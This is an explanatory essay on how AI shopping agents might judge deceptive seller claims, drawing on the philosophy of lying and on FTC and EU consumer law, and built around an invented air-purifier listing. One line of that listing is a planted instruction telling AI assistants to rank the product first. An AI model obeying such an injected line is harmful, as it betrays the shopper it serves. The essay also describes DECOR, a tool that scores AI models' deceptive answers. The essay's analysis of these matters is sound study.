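# What standard of deception should an AI agent be trained to detect?

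## What is an AI agent asked to detect when it looks for deception?

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Most agents run on large language models, and people now use them to compare products, book travel, negotiate prices and pay. The counterparty is the other side of a transaction, such as a seller, a website, or another agent trying to make the sale. Much of an agent's information about a product comes from text that the counterparty wrote.

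Some of what an agent reads is false, some is true but misleading, and much is ordinary salesmanship. An agent that believes all of it will waste its principal's money, but an agent that distrusts all of it can't buy anything, since even honest sellers praise their goods. Developers therefore need to train agents on a standard of deception, a rule that separates claims to discount or flag from claims to take at face value. This standard concerns how the agent judges what others tell it. Whether the agent itself tells the truth is a separate question with its own large literature.

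The word "deception" is ambiguous in such a rule, because philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether a seller who misleads buyers by accident has deceived them. A shopping agent will probably meet that case often.

### Lies, misleading truths, manipulation and persuasion

*Defining Manipulation*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025), illustrates most of the distinctions an agent needs with examples from selling. A marketer who announces that a product will cure baldness, knowing that it won't, is lying. A company that says "dozens of satisfied customers" use its "natural pain medication" may be telling the literal truth, because the customers exist and are satisfied. But if no evidence shows that the medicine helps anyone, the company has misled its buyers with a true statement. Manipulation need not involve a false belief. After the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, introduced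 a new regulation, banks urged customers to sign up for costly overdraft programmes with lines such as "STAY PROTECTED", which Sunstein reads as an attempt to alarm them. By contrast, a salesperson who gives a buyer good reasons to think that a particular car suits her needs is persuading her.

In practice, lies, misleading truths and manipulation overlap. A politician who uses gripping imagery to suggest that the country will end if the other side wins is playing on voters' fears and, as Sunstein grants, also trying to plant a false belief. A sales page can do both in one sentence. But identifying each category requires different facts. To show that someone lied, one has to know what the speaker believed. Showing that a truth misled requires knowing what the audience came to believe, and showing manipulation requires knowing how the audience decided, which is harder still to observe.

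Philosophers have studied lying more than other kinds of deception. The traditional definition, which James Edwin Mahon sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four conditions: someone makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. Mahon cites a Jean-Paul Sartre story in which a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. By chance the comrade is there, so the prisoner has lied even though his statement is true. False statements that aren't lies are common in commerce. For example, a shop may copy a wrong battery life from the manufacturer's data sheet and publish it, believing it to be correct. This misinforms the buyer as much as a lie would.

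Under the condition that a lie must be addressed to a person, Mahon says one cannot lie to robots, goldfish or dogs, at least if one believes that they are not persons. He does allow that one can lie to a person through a machine, for example by typing false answers into a bank's cash machine. A false product description that a shopping agent reads for its principal presumably also counts as lying to a person. It is less clear what to call text that a seller aims only at software and that no human will ever read.

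Haggling is also a difficult case. The philosopher Thomas Carson, whose view Mahon reports, holds that a liar must warrant the truth of a statement, which means assuring others that they can rely on it. If two hardened negotiators each say "That is the highest I can go", and each knows the other says such things routinely, neither gives that assurance, so on Carson's view neither lies. An agent that flagged every bluff about a final price as deception would misunderstand haggling and would probably be useless as a negotiator.

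### What it takes to deceive someone

A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but deception occurs only if someone ends up with a false belief. A person can also deceive without making a statement, for example by packing a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief, or by wearing a police uniform. True statements can deceive too. The traditional definition, in Mahon's wording, is "to intentionally cause to have a false belief", where the deceiver knows or believes that the belief is false.

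Nearly every part of that definition has drawn an objection, and several of the objections matter to anyone writing rules for a shopping agent. The definition requires the deceiver to know that the belief is false. In one case Mahon discusses, Michael has no view about whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is dangerous. Under Carson's definition, this is deception, and a seller who vouches for a product without having tested it looks a lot like Michael. The definition also requires the victim to acquire a false belief. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan think one can also deceive by keeping someone in an error they already had, by making them lose a true belief, or by preventing them from gaining one, for instance by hiding a section of the newspaper. They include omissions, such as standing by while somebody believes a news story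 that one knows to be false.

Mahon doubts some of these wider versions, and his doubt seems justified for a buying agent. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. Every listing leaves out most of what is true about a product, so on the widest definition almost any omission that keeps a buyer ignorant could count as deception. A workable rule has to cover only omissions that cause a buyer to believe something false or that break a duty to disclose.

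In this literature, a true statement made in order to mislead is called a palter. An academic palters, for example, when she books a hotel room as "Dr" in the hope that the staff will take her for a wealthier physician. People have long argued about whether paltering is better than lying, and many think it is. In a familiar test case, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw the son in good health yesterday but knows that he has since died. Many people find "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" more acceptable than "He's fine".

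Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that misleading is, other things being equal, no better than lying, and that outside some very special contexts a person who feels the need to deceive may as well lie. A listener who assumes that the speaker is cooperating can hardly avoid drawing the misleading inference, since conversation depends on such inferences. This weakens the defence that the listener shares the blame for drawing it. *Better lie* goes further and argues that deliberate misleading is generally worse than lying, because it exploits the greater trust required for the hearer to supply the missing step in good faith. Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, thinks that both camps have overlooked the broader category of dishonest communication, which need not involve lying.

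An agent doesn't need to settle this debate. The ranking concerns how badly the speaker behaved, and a buyer who ends up with the same false belief loses the same money either way. But the agent shouldn't exempt a claim because it is literally true, since nobody in the debate denies that a true sentence can deceive. Palters do take more work to check than false statements, which an agent can compare directly with the facts. For a palter, it first has to work out what a reader would conclude from the true statement, then compare that conclusion with the facts.

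### Manipulation

Manipulation is harder to define. Robert Noggle's survey *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three rough groups. Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses reason, often by staying hidden. That fits subliminal advertising but not nagging and guilt trips, which are hard for the target to miss. Others treat manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator gets the target to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief, an unwarranted fear or misplaced attention. This fits Shakespeare's Iago, who feeds Othello unfounded suspicions, but has trouble with peer pressure, which can work without anyone being wrong about anything. Still others describe manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion, though most of them claim only that some manipulation works this way.

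Noggle proposes that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery leads the target into a faulty mental state, while pressure leads her to act against her better judgement, like a parent who finally buys the phone to stop the nagging. He concedes that the part about pressure may not convince everyone. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features with no sharp boundary, rather than defining it by necessary and sufficient conditions. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that for practical purposes one can skip the definition and ask about the particular feature that prompted the complaint, such as whether the influence is hidden, plays on a weakness, or wears down self-control.

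Sunstein also doubts that one definition can cover all manipulation, and settles for a workable one. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), he called an action manipulative if it did not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. In his 2025 chapter, he defines manipulation as "a form of trickery" that fails to respect this capacity. He also offers a broader version that replaces "trickery" with "influence" and excludes lies and deception, and he thinks it may be the best available for law and policy. He has reason to keep both versions, because a guilt trip may trick nobody, as he concedes in the chapter. He gives an example in the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), where he tells the interviewer that he has two children and two dogs and will be dispirited if people dislike his book. He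 then calls this an act of manipulation, but goes on to define manipulation as trickery.

If the experts can't agree on where manipulation begins, a developer who asks annotators to mark it will get inconsistent answers. A false belief is a better boundary for deception. Gregory Klass, a law professor at Georgetown, points out in *The Law of Deception* (2018) that people prefer Pepsi in blind tastings and Coke when they know which is which. Coca-Cola's advertising has apparently changed their tastes, but it is hard to name any false belief it has given them. Klass adds that the law rarely attaches consequences to this kind of manipulation between adults, partly because people are sceptical of officials who try to tell good preferences from bad ones. Manipulation can still harm a principal, and an agent may well need a rule for it. But that rule should probably be separate from the one for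 deception, because one can check a belief against the facts and there is nothing comparable to check a preference against.

### Intent or effect

Suppose Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians" on Friday. She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. She has deceived him according to the dictionary definition, which is to cause someone to believe what is false. Mahon, who gives this example, lists philosophers on both sides. Many deny that anyone can deceive by accident, and use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent.

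Work on manipulation divides in a similar way. Some writers in Noggle's survey require the manipulator to believe that the reasons he offers are bad, while others, including Sunstein, ask whether the reasons are in fact bad. Michael Klenk's view is somewhere in between. He thinks manipulators are negligent, in that they don't care whether their method shows the target any real reason to do what the manipulator wants.

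The case for requiring intent is strong when the question is whether to blame someone. Nobody thinks that Steffi did anything wrong. Calling a shop deceptive is an accusation, and people reasonably want to know whether the owner meant to mislead before they join in. In US law, a court can find a falsehood without looking into the speaker's mind, and then use the speaker's state of mind to set the consequences. *Meaning, Purpose, and Cause in the Law of Deception* (Klass, 2012) explains that someone who knowingly or recklessly makes a false statement to the other party to a contract may face punitive damages, while someone who was merely negligent owes compensation. If a material falsehood was nobody's fault, the other party can only get out of the contract.

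Klass argues that laws against deception identify their targets by three different methods, which lawyers tend to confuse. Laws he calls interpretive prohibit false statements, so a court decides what the words meant by everyday standards and whether that was true. These laws miss a good deal of deception, such as that in *Schneider v. Heath*, an English case of 1813 in which a shipowner kept a boat afloat so that the buyer would not discover its rotten hull. Klass treats the trick as involving no false assertion. A purpose-based law covers the shipowner's act because he did it to hide the rot. If he had left the boat in the water because the dry dock was full, the same act would not have been concealment.

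What Klass calls causal-predictive laws regulate a practice according to its likely effect on people's beliefs, and they don't require a falsehood or a bad motive. In New York, the drafter of a printed consumer contract can't use it as evidence unless the type is legible and at least 8 points high, and nobody has to show that the small print was false or that the drafter meant harm. The prediction about beliefs rests on common sense in that case, but it can also rest on experiment or psychological theory. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, gave about 800 recent mortgage customers one of two disclosure forms and quizzed them on the contents. It concluded that the existing forms failed to convey key information and that another format would do significantly better. As an example of a prediction from theory, a cheap printer that needs expensive cartridges can mislead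 buyers without any false statement, because those who misjudge how much they will print will also misjudge what the printer costs them.

Each method has limits. Examining purpose works only when someone can prove what the purpose was. Interpretation works only for provably false assertions. In Klass's view, prediction works only for practices that recur in much the same form across many transactions.

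A shopping agent almost never has evidence about a seller's state of mind, because it sees only a page and has no internal emails or witnesses. It therefore can't use purpose as its main test. But thousands of other buyers usually see the same page, which provides the repetition that the predictive method needs, so an effect-based standard looks like the natural choice for listings. In a negotiation by chat, where the counterparty improvises, the agent has less evidence and may have to check particular statements instead.

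However, defining deception by its effect alone covers too much. Klass (2018) imagines taking his office umbrella home in the rain one evening and carrying it back the next morning. A colleague who knows that he follows the forecast sees him and wrongly infers that more rain is coming. He has caused a false belief, but it would be strange to say that he has deceived her. He therefore defines deception as an act or omission that "wrongfully causes a false belief in another", where "wrongfully" means in breach of some duty. Intending to fool the colleague would be such a breach, and in some settings so would carelessness. Shiffrin (2019), in *Learning About Deception From Lawyers*, urges philosophers to follow the law in recognising negligent deception, and considers cases in which it may be wrong even though intentional deception about the same information would be permissible. A duty of care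 is a modest demand on sellers, because a shop that publishes a battery life is usually better placed to check it than the customer is.

Computer scientists who build deception detectors have also started to set intent aside. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) looks for observable distortions of information because intent is "unobservable". It audits what AI models write, not what sellers claim, but its design is instructive. It splits the background information for a task into single facts and weights each from 1 to 3 by how much the conclusion depends on it. It then scores the model's answer on each fact for omission, falsification, evasion and obscurity, and averages the four scores. The overall deception index is the weighted average of these results across all the facts. DECOR outperformed the rival text-only methods, including a judge model whose instructions defined deceptive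 intent.

DECOR receives the background facts as input, so it can detect what an answer leaves out. A shopping agent has only the listing and whatever else it can look up. If the standard for deception doesn't require intent, the agent no longer has to work out what the seller intended, but the truth about the product is still hidden from it.

An agent should not ignore intent entirely. Klass quotes an old explanation that judges declined to define fraud "lest the craft of men should find ways of committing fraud" that escaped the definition. Purpose-based laws cover tricks that no legislator could have listed in advance, and an agent that ignores purpose loses some of that coverage. Signs of bad faith in one part of a page are also a reason to trust the rest of it less. An agent should probably treat intent as evidence, and establish it before reporting a seller to anyone. It doesn't need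 to establish intent before declining to rely on a claim, because that accuses nobody.

### One listing, and what a standard has to fix

An invented listing will serve as the example from here on. A shopper asks an agent to find an air purifier for a bedroom, for less than £150. One candidate costs £120, and its page contains these six lines:

- (a) A headline that promises "the freshest air you will ever breathe".
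- (b) The statement that the machine "removes 99.97% of particles", which is true only in a small test chamber.
- (c) The price, as "was £240, now £120". The purifier never sold at £240.
- (d) A countdown timer next to the offer, which restarts when it runs out.
- (e) A subscription for replacement filters, with the box already ticked. Clause 14 of the terms discloses it.
- (f) A line telling AI assistants to rank this product first.

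To decide what to do about any of these, the agent needs a standard that specifies whose belief counts, as well as a definition of deception. US law judges advertising by its effect on a reasonable consumer, a hypothetical buyer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. The agent, though, works for one actual principal, who may be more trusting or much more expert than that buyer, and the agent itself does the reading. The choice is hard to avoid with line (f), because the seller wrote it for software.

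The standard must also set how many people a claim has to mislead before it counts as deceptive. Thousands of shoppers may see the page, and someone will misread almost anything on it, for example by taking line (a) for a laboratory result. If misleading one person is enough, the agent will flag most advertising, including the vague praise that lawyers call puffery. Requiring a majority would let a seller mislead four buyers in ten.

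Another question is how much the false belief must matter. Lawyers call a claim material if it is likely to affect the buyer's choice, and the weights in DECOR are an attempt at something similar. The £240 in line (c) might decide the purchase for a shopper who loves a bargain but not matter to one who only wants to know how well the machine handles pollen.

The agent also has to be sure enough that a price is invented before it flags it. Whoever invents the listing knows that the purifier never sold at £240, but the agent doesn't. It may find three months of price history with no £240 in it, which is suggestive but doesn't rule out a £240 price before then. Flagging an honest price is a false alarm, and the principal may miss a good purifier as a result. If the agent misses an invented price, the principal may pay £120 for a machine that was never worth more. The right threshold depends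 on how much harm each error does, so it may differ between a £120 appliance and a mortgage.

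## How did the law come to judge deception by a reasonable consumer?

Any rule against deceptive selling also settles how careful buyers have to be. Under *caveat emptor* ("let the buyer beware"), the traditional rule in Roman and English law, a buyer was responsible for inspecting the goods and bore the loss if he missed a defect. But he could still sue a seller who had misled him on purpose (Dickinson, 2025, *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*).

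Lawsuits are a poor remedy for small losses, though, because hardly anyone goes to court over a jar of face cream. In the twentieth century, public agencies took over part of the work of policing deception, and they had to decide whom to protect. For decades, US judges held that the law protected nearly everyone, including the foolish. The reasonable consumer standard came later and limited that protection.

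### The ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous

US judges took a phrase describing the buyer they were protecting from a toothbrush case, *Florence Mfg. Co. v. J. C. Dowd & Co* (1910). A company known for its "Keepclean" brushes sued a rival that sold "Sta-Kleen" toothbrushes in a box with similar red lettering. The judges of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, found it unnecessary to decide whether the rival had copied on purpose. They reasoned that an honest seller would stop of his own accord and that a court should stop a dishonest one. They wrote that the law protects ordinary buyers, who go by general impressions and include "the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous".

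This generosity placed little burden on honest sellers because, as the judges said, anyone naming a toothbrush can easily find a name that nobody will confuse with a competitor's. Later courts used the same phrase in cases about what sellers claimed for their products. The reasoning fits those cases less well, because banning a claim that a few people misread also withholds it from everyone who would read it correctly.

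Congress created the FTC in 1914 to police unfair methods of competition. The agency generally had to show a threat to competitors as well as to customers until 1938, when Congress added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to the statute. The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Federal Trade Commission v. Standard Education Soc* (1937) before that change. Salesmen had told people that their standing in the community had earned them a free encyclopedia, and that they need pay only $69.50 for loose-leaf updates. The salesmen said the usual price was $150 or even $200, but $69.50 was the regular price for the books and the updates together. Line (c) of the air purifier listing, "was £240, now £120", uses the same tactic of inventing a higher price.

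The FTC ordered the company to stop. A lower court, the Second Circuit, struck out the part of the order about free books because it could not believe that a buyer would be "fatuous enough" to fall for the story. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that a citizen has no duty to suspect the people he deals with and that "laws are made to protect the trusting as well as the suspicious". The Second Circuit gave up its view reluctantly. In *Book-Of-The-Month Club, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1953), its judges upheld another FTC order because they felt "obliged" to, and quoted their own overruled warning that "too solicitous a censorship is worse than any evils it may correct".

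The Second Circuit protected credulous buyers most fully in *Charles of the Ritz Distributors Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1944). A cosmetics company that had sold about $1 million worth of "Rejuvenescence Cream" in the 1930s argued that no straight-thinking person would expect a cream to restore her youth. The judges replied with the toothbrush quotation and added that plenty of people, like Ponce de Leon, were still looking for the fountain of youth. No customer had testified that the name fooled her, but the court did not require such testimony because a representation with a "capacity to deceive" was already unlawful. The evidence about what buyers understood came from a dermatologist, who thought that the average woman might take the name to promise a modern miracle. On that testimony, the company would probably have lost under a reasonable-consumer test too.

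It is harder to say that of another case from the same year. The FTC objected to the claim that a dye would "color hair permanently", because new hair would still grow in its natural colour. Its evidence was one woman's statement that others might misunderstand the claim, although she did not. The court upheld the order. Gellhorn (1969), in *Proof of Consumer Deception Before the Federal Trade Commission*, calls the case extreme but thinks it illustrates the general pattern, in which courts usually upheld an order if someone, at any level of intelligence, might find and believe a misleading meaning. He also wonders why the FTC discussed the audience's intelligence at all, since it mostly relied on its own intuition when it could have found out who saw an advertisement and measured what they understood.

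Judges were still quoting the toothbrush case in *Harsam Distributors, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1959), about a perfume labeled "Compounded in France." Four years later, the FTC limited the toothbrush case's standard. Heinz Kirchner sold a swimming aid to wear under a bathing suit and called it "thin and invisible" when it was neither. The FTC declined to treat this as deception. It reasoned that a claim does not become deceptive just because "an insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of its audience will misunderstand it unreasonably. For example, a few misguided people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but an American baker can still sell Danish pastry.

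*Kirchner* is less of a turning point than its fame suggests. The FTC still issued an order against Kirchner, which he challenged in the Ninth Circuit in *Heinz W. Kirchner, D.b.a. Universe Company, Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent* (1964). The FTC's pastry opinion also repeats that the agency must protect the gullible as well as the cautious. *The Federal Trade Commission's Evolving Deception Policy* (Karns, 1988) cites this passage against those who later relied on the opinion.

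### The 1983 test

James Miller, who became chairman of the FTC in 1981, wanted a firmer limit. He told Congress that after 44 years the meaning of "deceptive" was still unclear to businesses, consumers and the agency. He also complained that the FTC had banned practices because they might mislead "an unreasonable few", even when those practices could benefit most consumers. Congress declined to write his definition into the statute. A House committee instead asked for a neutral account of the agency's policy, but sent back the one it received in October 1983 as too argumentative.

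The FTC's majority adopted the test anyway, in *Cliffdale Associates* (1984). Cliffdale sold the Ball-Matic Gas Saver Valve by mail order, promising up to 20% better fuel economy and "100 Extra Miles Between Fill-ups". Many of the people who praised the valve in its advertisements were business associates of its marketers. An administrative law judge had found the advertising deceptive under the old standard, a "tendency and capacity" to mislead. Miller's majority called that standard circular and replaced it. Two commissioners objected to the replacement, though they agreed that Cliffdale had broken the law.

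The FTC (1983) set out the test in its *Policy Statement on Deception*. A practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer.
2. The consumer is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The representation, omission or practice is material, which means that it is likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct.

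A practice can be "likely to mislead" even if it hasn't misled anyone. The words of an express claim establish its meaning. For implied claims, the FTC examines the whole advertisement and sometimes asks for outside evidence, such as a survey. Leaving out information that consumers would have liked to know is deceptive only if that information would have stopped something else from misleading them. A buying agent needs a rule close to this one.

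The FTC also treats an advertisement as deceptive if the seller has no reasonable basis for a factual claim in it. Most such claims imply that the seller has grounds for them, so a buyer who relies on those grounds is misled if they don't exist. A seller who, like Michael, vouched for a bridge without any view on whether it was safe would therefore have deceived people even if the bridge held.

The materiality requirement excludes trivial errors from what counts as deception. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, along with claims about health, safety, cost or what a product is for. The purifier's invented £240 would fall under that presumption. In other cases the agency may want evidence, for example that products with the advertised feature cost more than comparable products without it. Materiality depends on what buyers care about, so a false statement about a real difference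 between two products is immaterial if nobody cares about that difference. Buyers don't need good reasons for their preferences. If they want one kind of wood for no technical reason, a false claim to be selling that wood is still material.

### How many buyers, and which ones

A claim can be deceptive even if most reasonable people read it correctly. The FTC wrote in an endnote that a material practice is deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers", but it gave no number. In *Consumer Miscomprehension as a Challenge to FTC Prosecutions of Deceptive Advertising*, Preston and Richards (1986) reviewed older cases to see how small a misled group had been enough for a finding of deception. The lowest figures they accept as sound are 9% for an arthritis remedy in 1952, 14% for price tickets on watches in 1964 and 15% for Firestone tyres in 1972. One claim in the Firestone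 case did not qualify as deceptive because only 1.4% of those surveyed had seen it in the advertising. Later cases typically relied on larger shares, such as the 62 to 65% misled by Sun Oil.

Advertisers reply that some people will misunderstand any message. In a study funded by their trade association, researchers showed 2,700 people in shopping malls two short television clips each, then asked them to mark six statements about each clip as true or false. The clips included news and entertainment as well as advertisements, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. Advertisers argue that if that much error is normal, only error above that level should count as deception.

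Beales and Muris (2015), in *FTC Consumer Protection at 100*, make a similar argument. Both supervised cases at the FTC in the 1980s, and they think the endnote has since replaced the standard. In 2013 the agency ruled against the makers of POM Wonderful pomegranate juice after its commissioners read the advertisements and decided for themselves what a significant minority would take from them. Beales and Muris would have preferred a survey. They also cite an FTC test of window advertisements, in which between 22 and 28% of people thought almost every household would save 47% on energy. The share varied little whether the advertisement promised "47%" or "up to 47%", or also gave the average saving.

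The window test is good evidence that the words "up to" did not cause the mistake, and it suggests that a sensible method is to compare an advertisement with a version that omits the suspect claim. It doesn't justify a flat allowance of 30%, because people misread some messages far more than others, and an average across many clips is a poor guide to any one of them. Such an allowance would also have excused Firestone, even though a mistake about tyres can kill someone. About 15% of those surveyed in that case took the advertising to make the claims at issue, which included a promise that the tyres were safe under all conditions.

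When a seller aims a practice at a particular group, the FTC judges it by its effect on a reasonable member of that group. Its example is the terminally ill, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims about cures. This rule can also favour the seller. The FTC judges a drug advertisement written for doctors in light of what doctors know, so a sentence that misleads patients in a magazine might be acceptable in a medical journal.

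The FTC also presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller intended to convey it. Without this presumption, a seller could aim a claim at gullible people and then argue that only gullible people believed it. If the purifier's maker wrote "removes 99.97% of particles" hoping shoppers would think the figure applied to their own bedrooms, it would struggle to argue that a reasonable reader would have taken it to apply to a test chamber. The FTC doesn't need to prove intent to find deception, but when it can, it has much less to prove about what a reasonable person would have understood.

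Finally, the FTC looks harder before it brings a case about products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to judge. If a company lies about the taste of its biscuits, customers won't buy a second packet. This policy guides where the FTC spends its effort and doesn't change the definition of deception. It doesn't help the seller of the air purifier, because people buy one only every few years and can't see whether it is catching particles. Beales and Muris discuss "credence goods", whose quality buyers can't readily judge even after using them, and a purifier is at least partly one of these.

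The leniency also depends on sellers wanting customers to come back. Dickinson notes that reaching one more person online costs a scammer almost nothing. A seller who plans to disappear next month has little reason to care about repeat business, so an agent probably shouldn't trust a listing more just because the item costs £5.

### Did the new test protect buyers less?

Michael Pertschuk, one of the two dissenting commissioners, argued that the new wording withdrew protection from the people who most needed it. He wrote that professional con men exploit common wishes, such as getting rich quickly or having some security in old age, and that their victims often admit in hindsight that they behaved quite unreasonably. Patricia Bailey, the other dissenter, expected the FTC's cases to get stuck in disputes about whether a consumer's interpretation was reasonable. She also worried that a passage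 equating materiality with injury might oblige the agency to show that people had relied on a claim and been harmed as a result. Karns shares much of this concern. He thinks the test makes ordinary buyers match wits with sellers who have put a great deal of time and attention into getting them to decide unreasonably.

Miller replied that the cases had long excluded outlandish misreadings and that the new test only described what the FTC already did. The historical record partly supports him. The old standard already required materiality and took the targeted audience into account, and its threshold of a "substantial number" of misled people resembles the new standard's significant minority. Even Karns, who thinks Miller's majority leaned too heavily on *Kirchner*, finds that in places it did little more than insert the words "reasonable consumer" into existing rules. He also points out that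 an earlier court decision Miller relied on had used "likelihood" and "tendency" to deceive interchangeably.

The rule about intended meanings covers some of Pertschuk's con men, but perhaps not all. Someone who reads a promise of easy riches as the swindler meant it has interpreted it reasonably, but she may still have been foolish to believe it. The FTC's test covers a consumer's "interpretation or reaction". If "reaction" includes belief, a defendant could argue, as the encyclopedia company did unsuccessfully in 1937, that no sensible person would have believed him. Anyone writing a standard for AI agents must also choose between asking what a claim means to a reader and asking whether the reader should have believed it.

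Three decades after the dissents, Beales and Muris criticised the FTC for the opposite fault, protecting inattentive consumers to the detriment of everyone else. The test's wording had not changed. The test seems to constrain the agency less than either side expected, and much depends on how the commissioners of the day read "reasonable" and "significant".

### Europe's average consumer

European judges arrived at a similar standard in a different way. In *Gut Springenheide* (1998), a German company sold eggs in packs marked "6-Korn", or six grains, although the six cereals made up only 60% of the hens' feed. A German court asked the European Court of Justice whether to judge the label by what buyers actually expected or by an objective standard that a judge could apply alone. The Court told it to consider the presumed expectations of an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and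 reasonably observant and circumspect". National judges who find this difficult may order a survey, but they are usually expected to decide without one.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 made this observant and circumspect consumer the general benchmark for misleading sales practices. On paper, Europeans have to protect themselves a little more than Americans do, because such a consumer sounds more careful than one who acts reasonably, and because the directive has no express counterpart to the FTC's significant minority rule.

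The directive makes up for this with a special rule for vulnerable people. If a practice is likely to distort the decisions only of an identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, courts judge it by the average member of that group, provided the trader could reasonably have foreseen the effect. The trader need not have targeted the group, whereas the FTC's rule for groups depends on whom a practice targets or mainly affects. European law therefore has a separate test for credulous people, while US judges in 1910 protected them as part of the general public.

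Until *Compass Banca* (2024), it was unclear how rational the average consumer was supposed to be. Compass Banca, an Italian lender, offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance. Italy's competition authority objected, partly because customers might think they could not have one without the other. An Italian court asked whether the average consumer was still the rational figure of classical economics, given what psychologists have since learned about bias. The Court of Justice kept the 1998 wording but accepted that constraints such as cognitive biases may impair a consumer's decisions. It also held that offering the loan and the insurance at the same time is not always unfair.

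After *Compass Banca*, a seller can't defend itself just by saying that an attentive customer would have resisted. But the ruling doesn't make every use of a known bias unlawful, and national courts still have to decide when a presentation distorts an ordinary customer's choice enough to be unlawful. The ruling is hard to adapt to AI agents because it allows for known human weaknesses, and an agent may have different ones.

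### Who has to take care when every buyer sees a different advertisement

Under both the American and the European tests, the seller and the buyer share responsibility for avoiding mistakes. The seller has to consider how ordinary people will understand the whole message. The buyer is expected to have some common knowledge, such as that not all Danish pastry is made in Denmark, and to ignore obvious puffery, but she doesn't have to investigate the seller.

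It makes sense for sellers to do much of the work of preventing misunderstanding, because one company can fix a sentence with less effort than a million readers would need to check it. But if the law made sellers do all of that work, they would stop saying useful things that someone might misread or that scientists had not fully settled. Beales and Muris give the example of Kellogg, which in 1984 advertised All-Bran with the National Cancer Institute's advice that a high-fibre diet may reduce the risk of some cancers. The evidence was uncertain, and the Food and Drug Administration threatened to seize the cereal. The FTC defended the campaign, and its staff later found that the fibre content of cereals rose faster once companies began to make such health claims in their advertising.

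This way of dividing the work assumes that a large audience sees much the same message, which is less and less true. Consumer lawyers told Bloomberg Law (*AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard*, 2026) that personalised advertising is weakening the standard. Lauren Willis, a professor at Loyola Law School, said sellers can now split consumers up and deceive "all these little groups in slightly different ways". Ceren Canal Aruoba of the Berkeley Research Group, a consulting firm, said that people used to get similar messages from television and radio, but that one now has to ask whom the reasonable consumer is being compared with, and courts will need more surveys to find out.

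Under the FTC's rule for targeted groups, each version of an ad would be judged by its effect on a reasonable member of the group that received it. That works for children or doctors, but less well for a group that exists only in an advertiser's software. Dickinson describes how scammers use data to show offers to the people most likely to fall for them, such as a fake endorsement by Kim Kardashian that only her fans see. If a seller has chosen its audience for being easy to fool, it is odd to ask what a "reasonable member" of that audience would believe. The European rule fits better here because it explicitly mentions credulity, and a seller that selects for credulity can foresee its effects.

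It is also hard to prove that a claim misled a significant minority, because often only the seller knows who saw it and in what form. A shopping agent faces the same difficulty. If the seller writes a new page for each visitor, no one else has read the page the agent sees, so the agent has to check individual statements, as it does when negotiating by chat.

Agents also change who takes care over a purchase. Canal Aruoba asked whether the reasonable consumer is still the decision maker once people rely on AI summaries and leave more of their choices to software. Rory Van Loo, a law professor at Boston University, told Bloomberg Law that people may become more trusting because they see a shopping agent as a helper, and that the law may need to recognise this extra vulnerability. A shopper who has left the purchase to an agent won't notice that £240 looks like an odd price for a small purifier,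 and if the agent doesn't notice either, nobody is taking the care that the law expects of the buyer.

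## How can a true statement deceive?

Lines (b) and (e) of the air purifier listing, on particles and replacement filters, are accurate in a narrow sense. A shopper could still wrongly conclude from the page that the machine will clear almost everything from her bedroom air and that £120 is all she will pay. An agent that checked each sentence against the facts would find nothing wrong with either.

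US law can treat a literally true advertisement as deceptive because it judges the advertisement on its net impression, the overall message that a reasonable consumer takes from it.

### The net-impression test

In its 1983 policy statement, the FTC borrowed a judge's phrase for the method, which is to look at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". The work falls into four steps:

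1. List the express claims, which are the ones the seller makes in so many words.
2. Infer the implied claims from the wording, the layout, the pictures and the kind of sale it is.
3. Decide what message the whole conveys to a reasonable consumer. It need not be the only message, or even the main one.
4. Check whether any qualification is prominent and clear enough to change that message.

Whoever applies the test then compares the message with the facts and asks whether the difference is material.

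A true statement can deceive by implying a false one. The makers of Listerine printed "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" on the label, directly before a list of uses that included colds and sore throats. The FTC concluded that the two phrases together implied that the mouthwash could prevent or cure a cold by killing germs. Layout alone can also imply a claim. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) describes a bookseller who mailed an advertisement printed on glossy paper, with a ripped left edge, a byline, page numbers and part of an unrelated article on the back. It looked like a review that a friend had torn out of a magazine, and a sticky note on the front read "Try this. It works! J." The FTC treats such a format as deceptive even if everything in the text is true, because people trust a review more than an advertisement.

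Implied claims range from almost explicit to so faint that readers disagree about whether they exist. The FTC's *In the Matter of CPC International Inc* (1991) concerned a magazine advertisement with the headline "Add Mazola, reduce cholesterol" and a picture of a fried chicken leg. The agency alleged that the ad implied that eating chicken fried in Mazola corn oil would lower cholesterol. Commissioner Deborah Owen was less sure, and argued that the vaguer an implied claim is, the more outside evidence the agency should need before deciding that consumers would see it.

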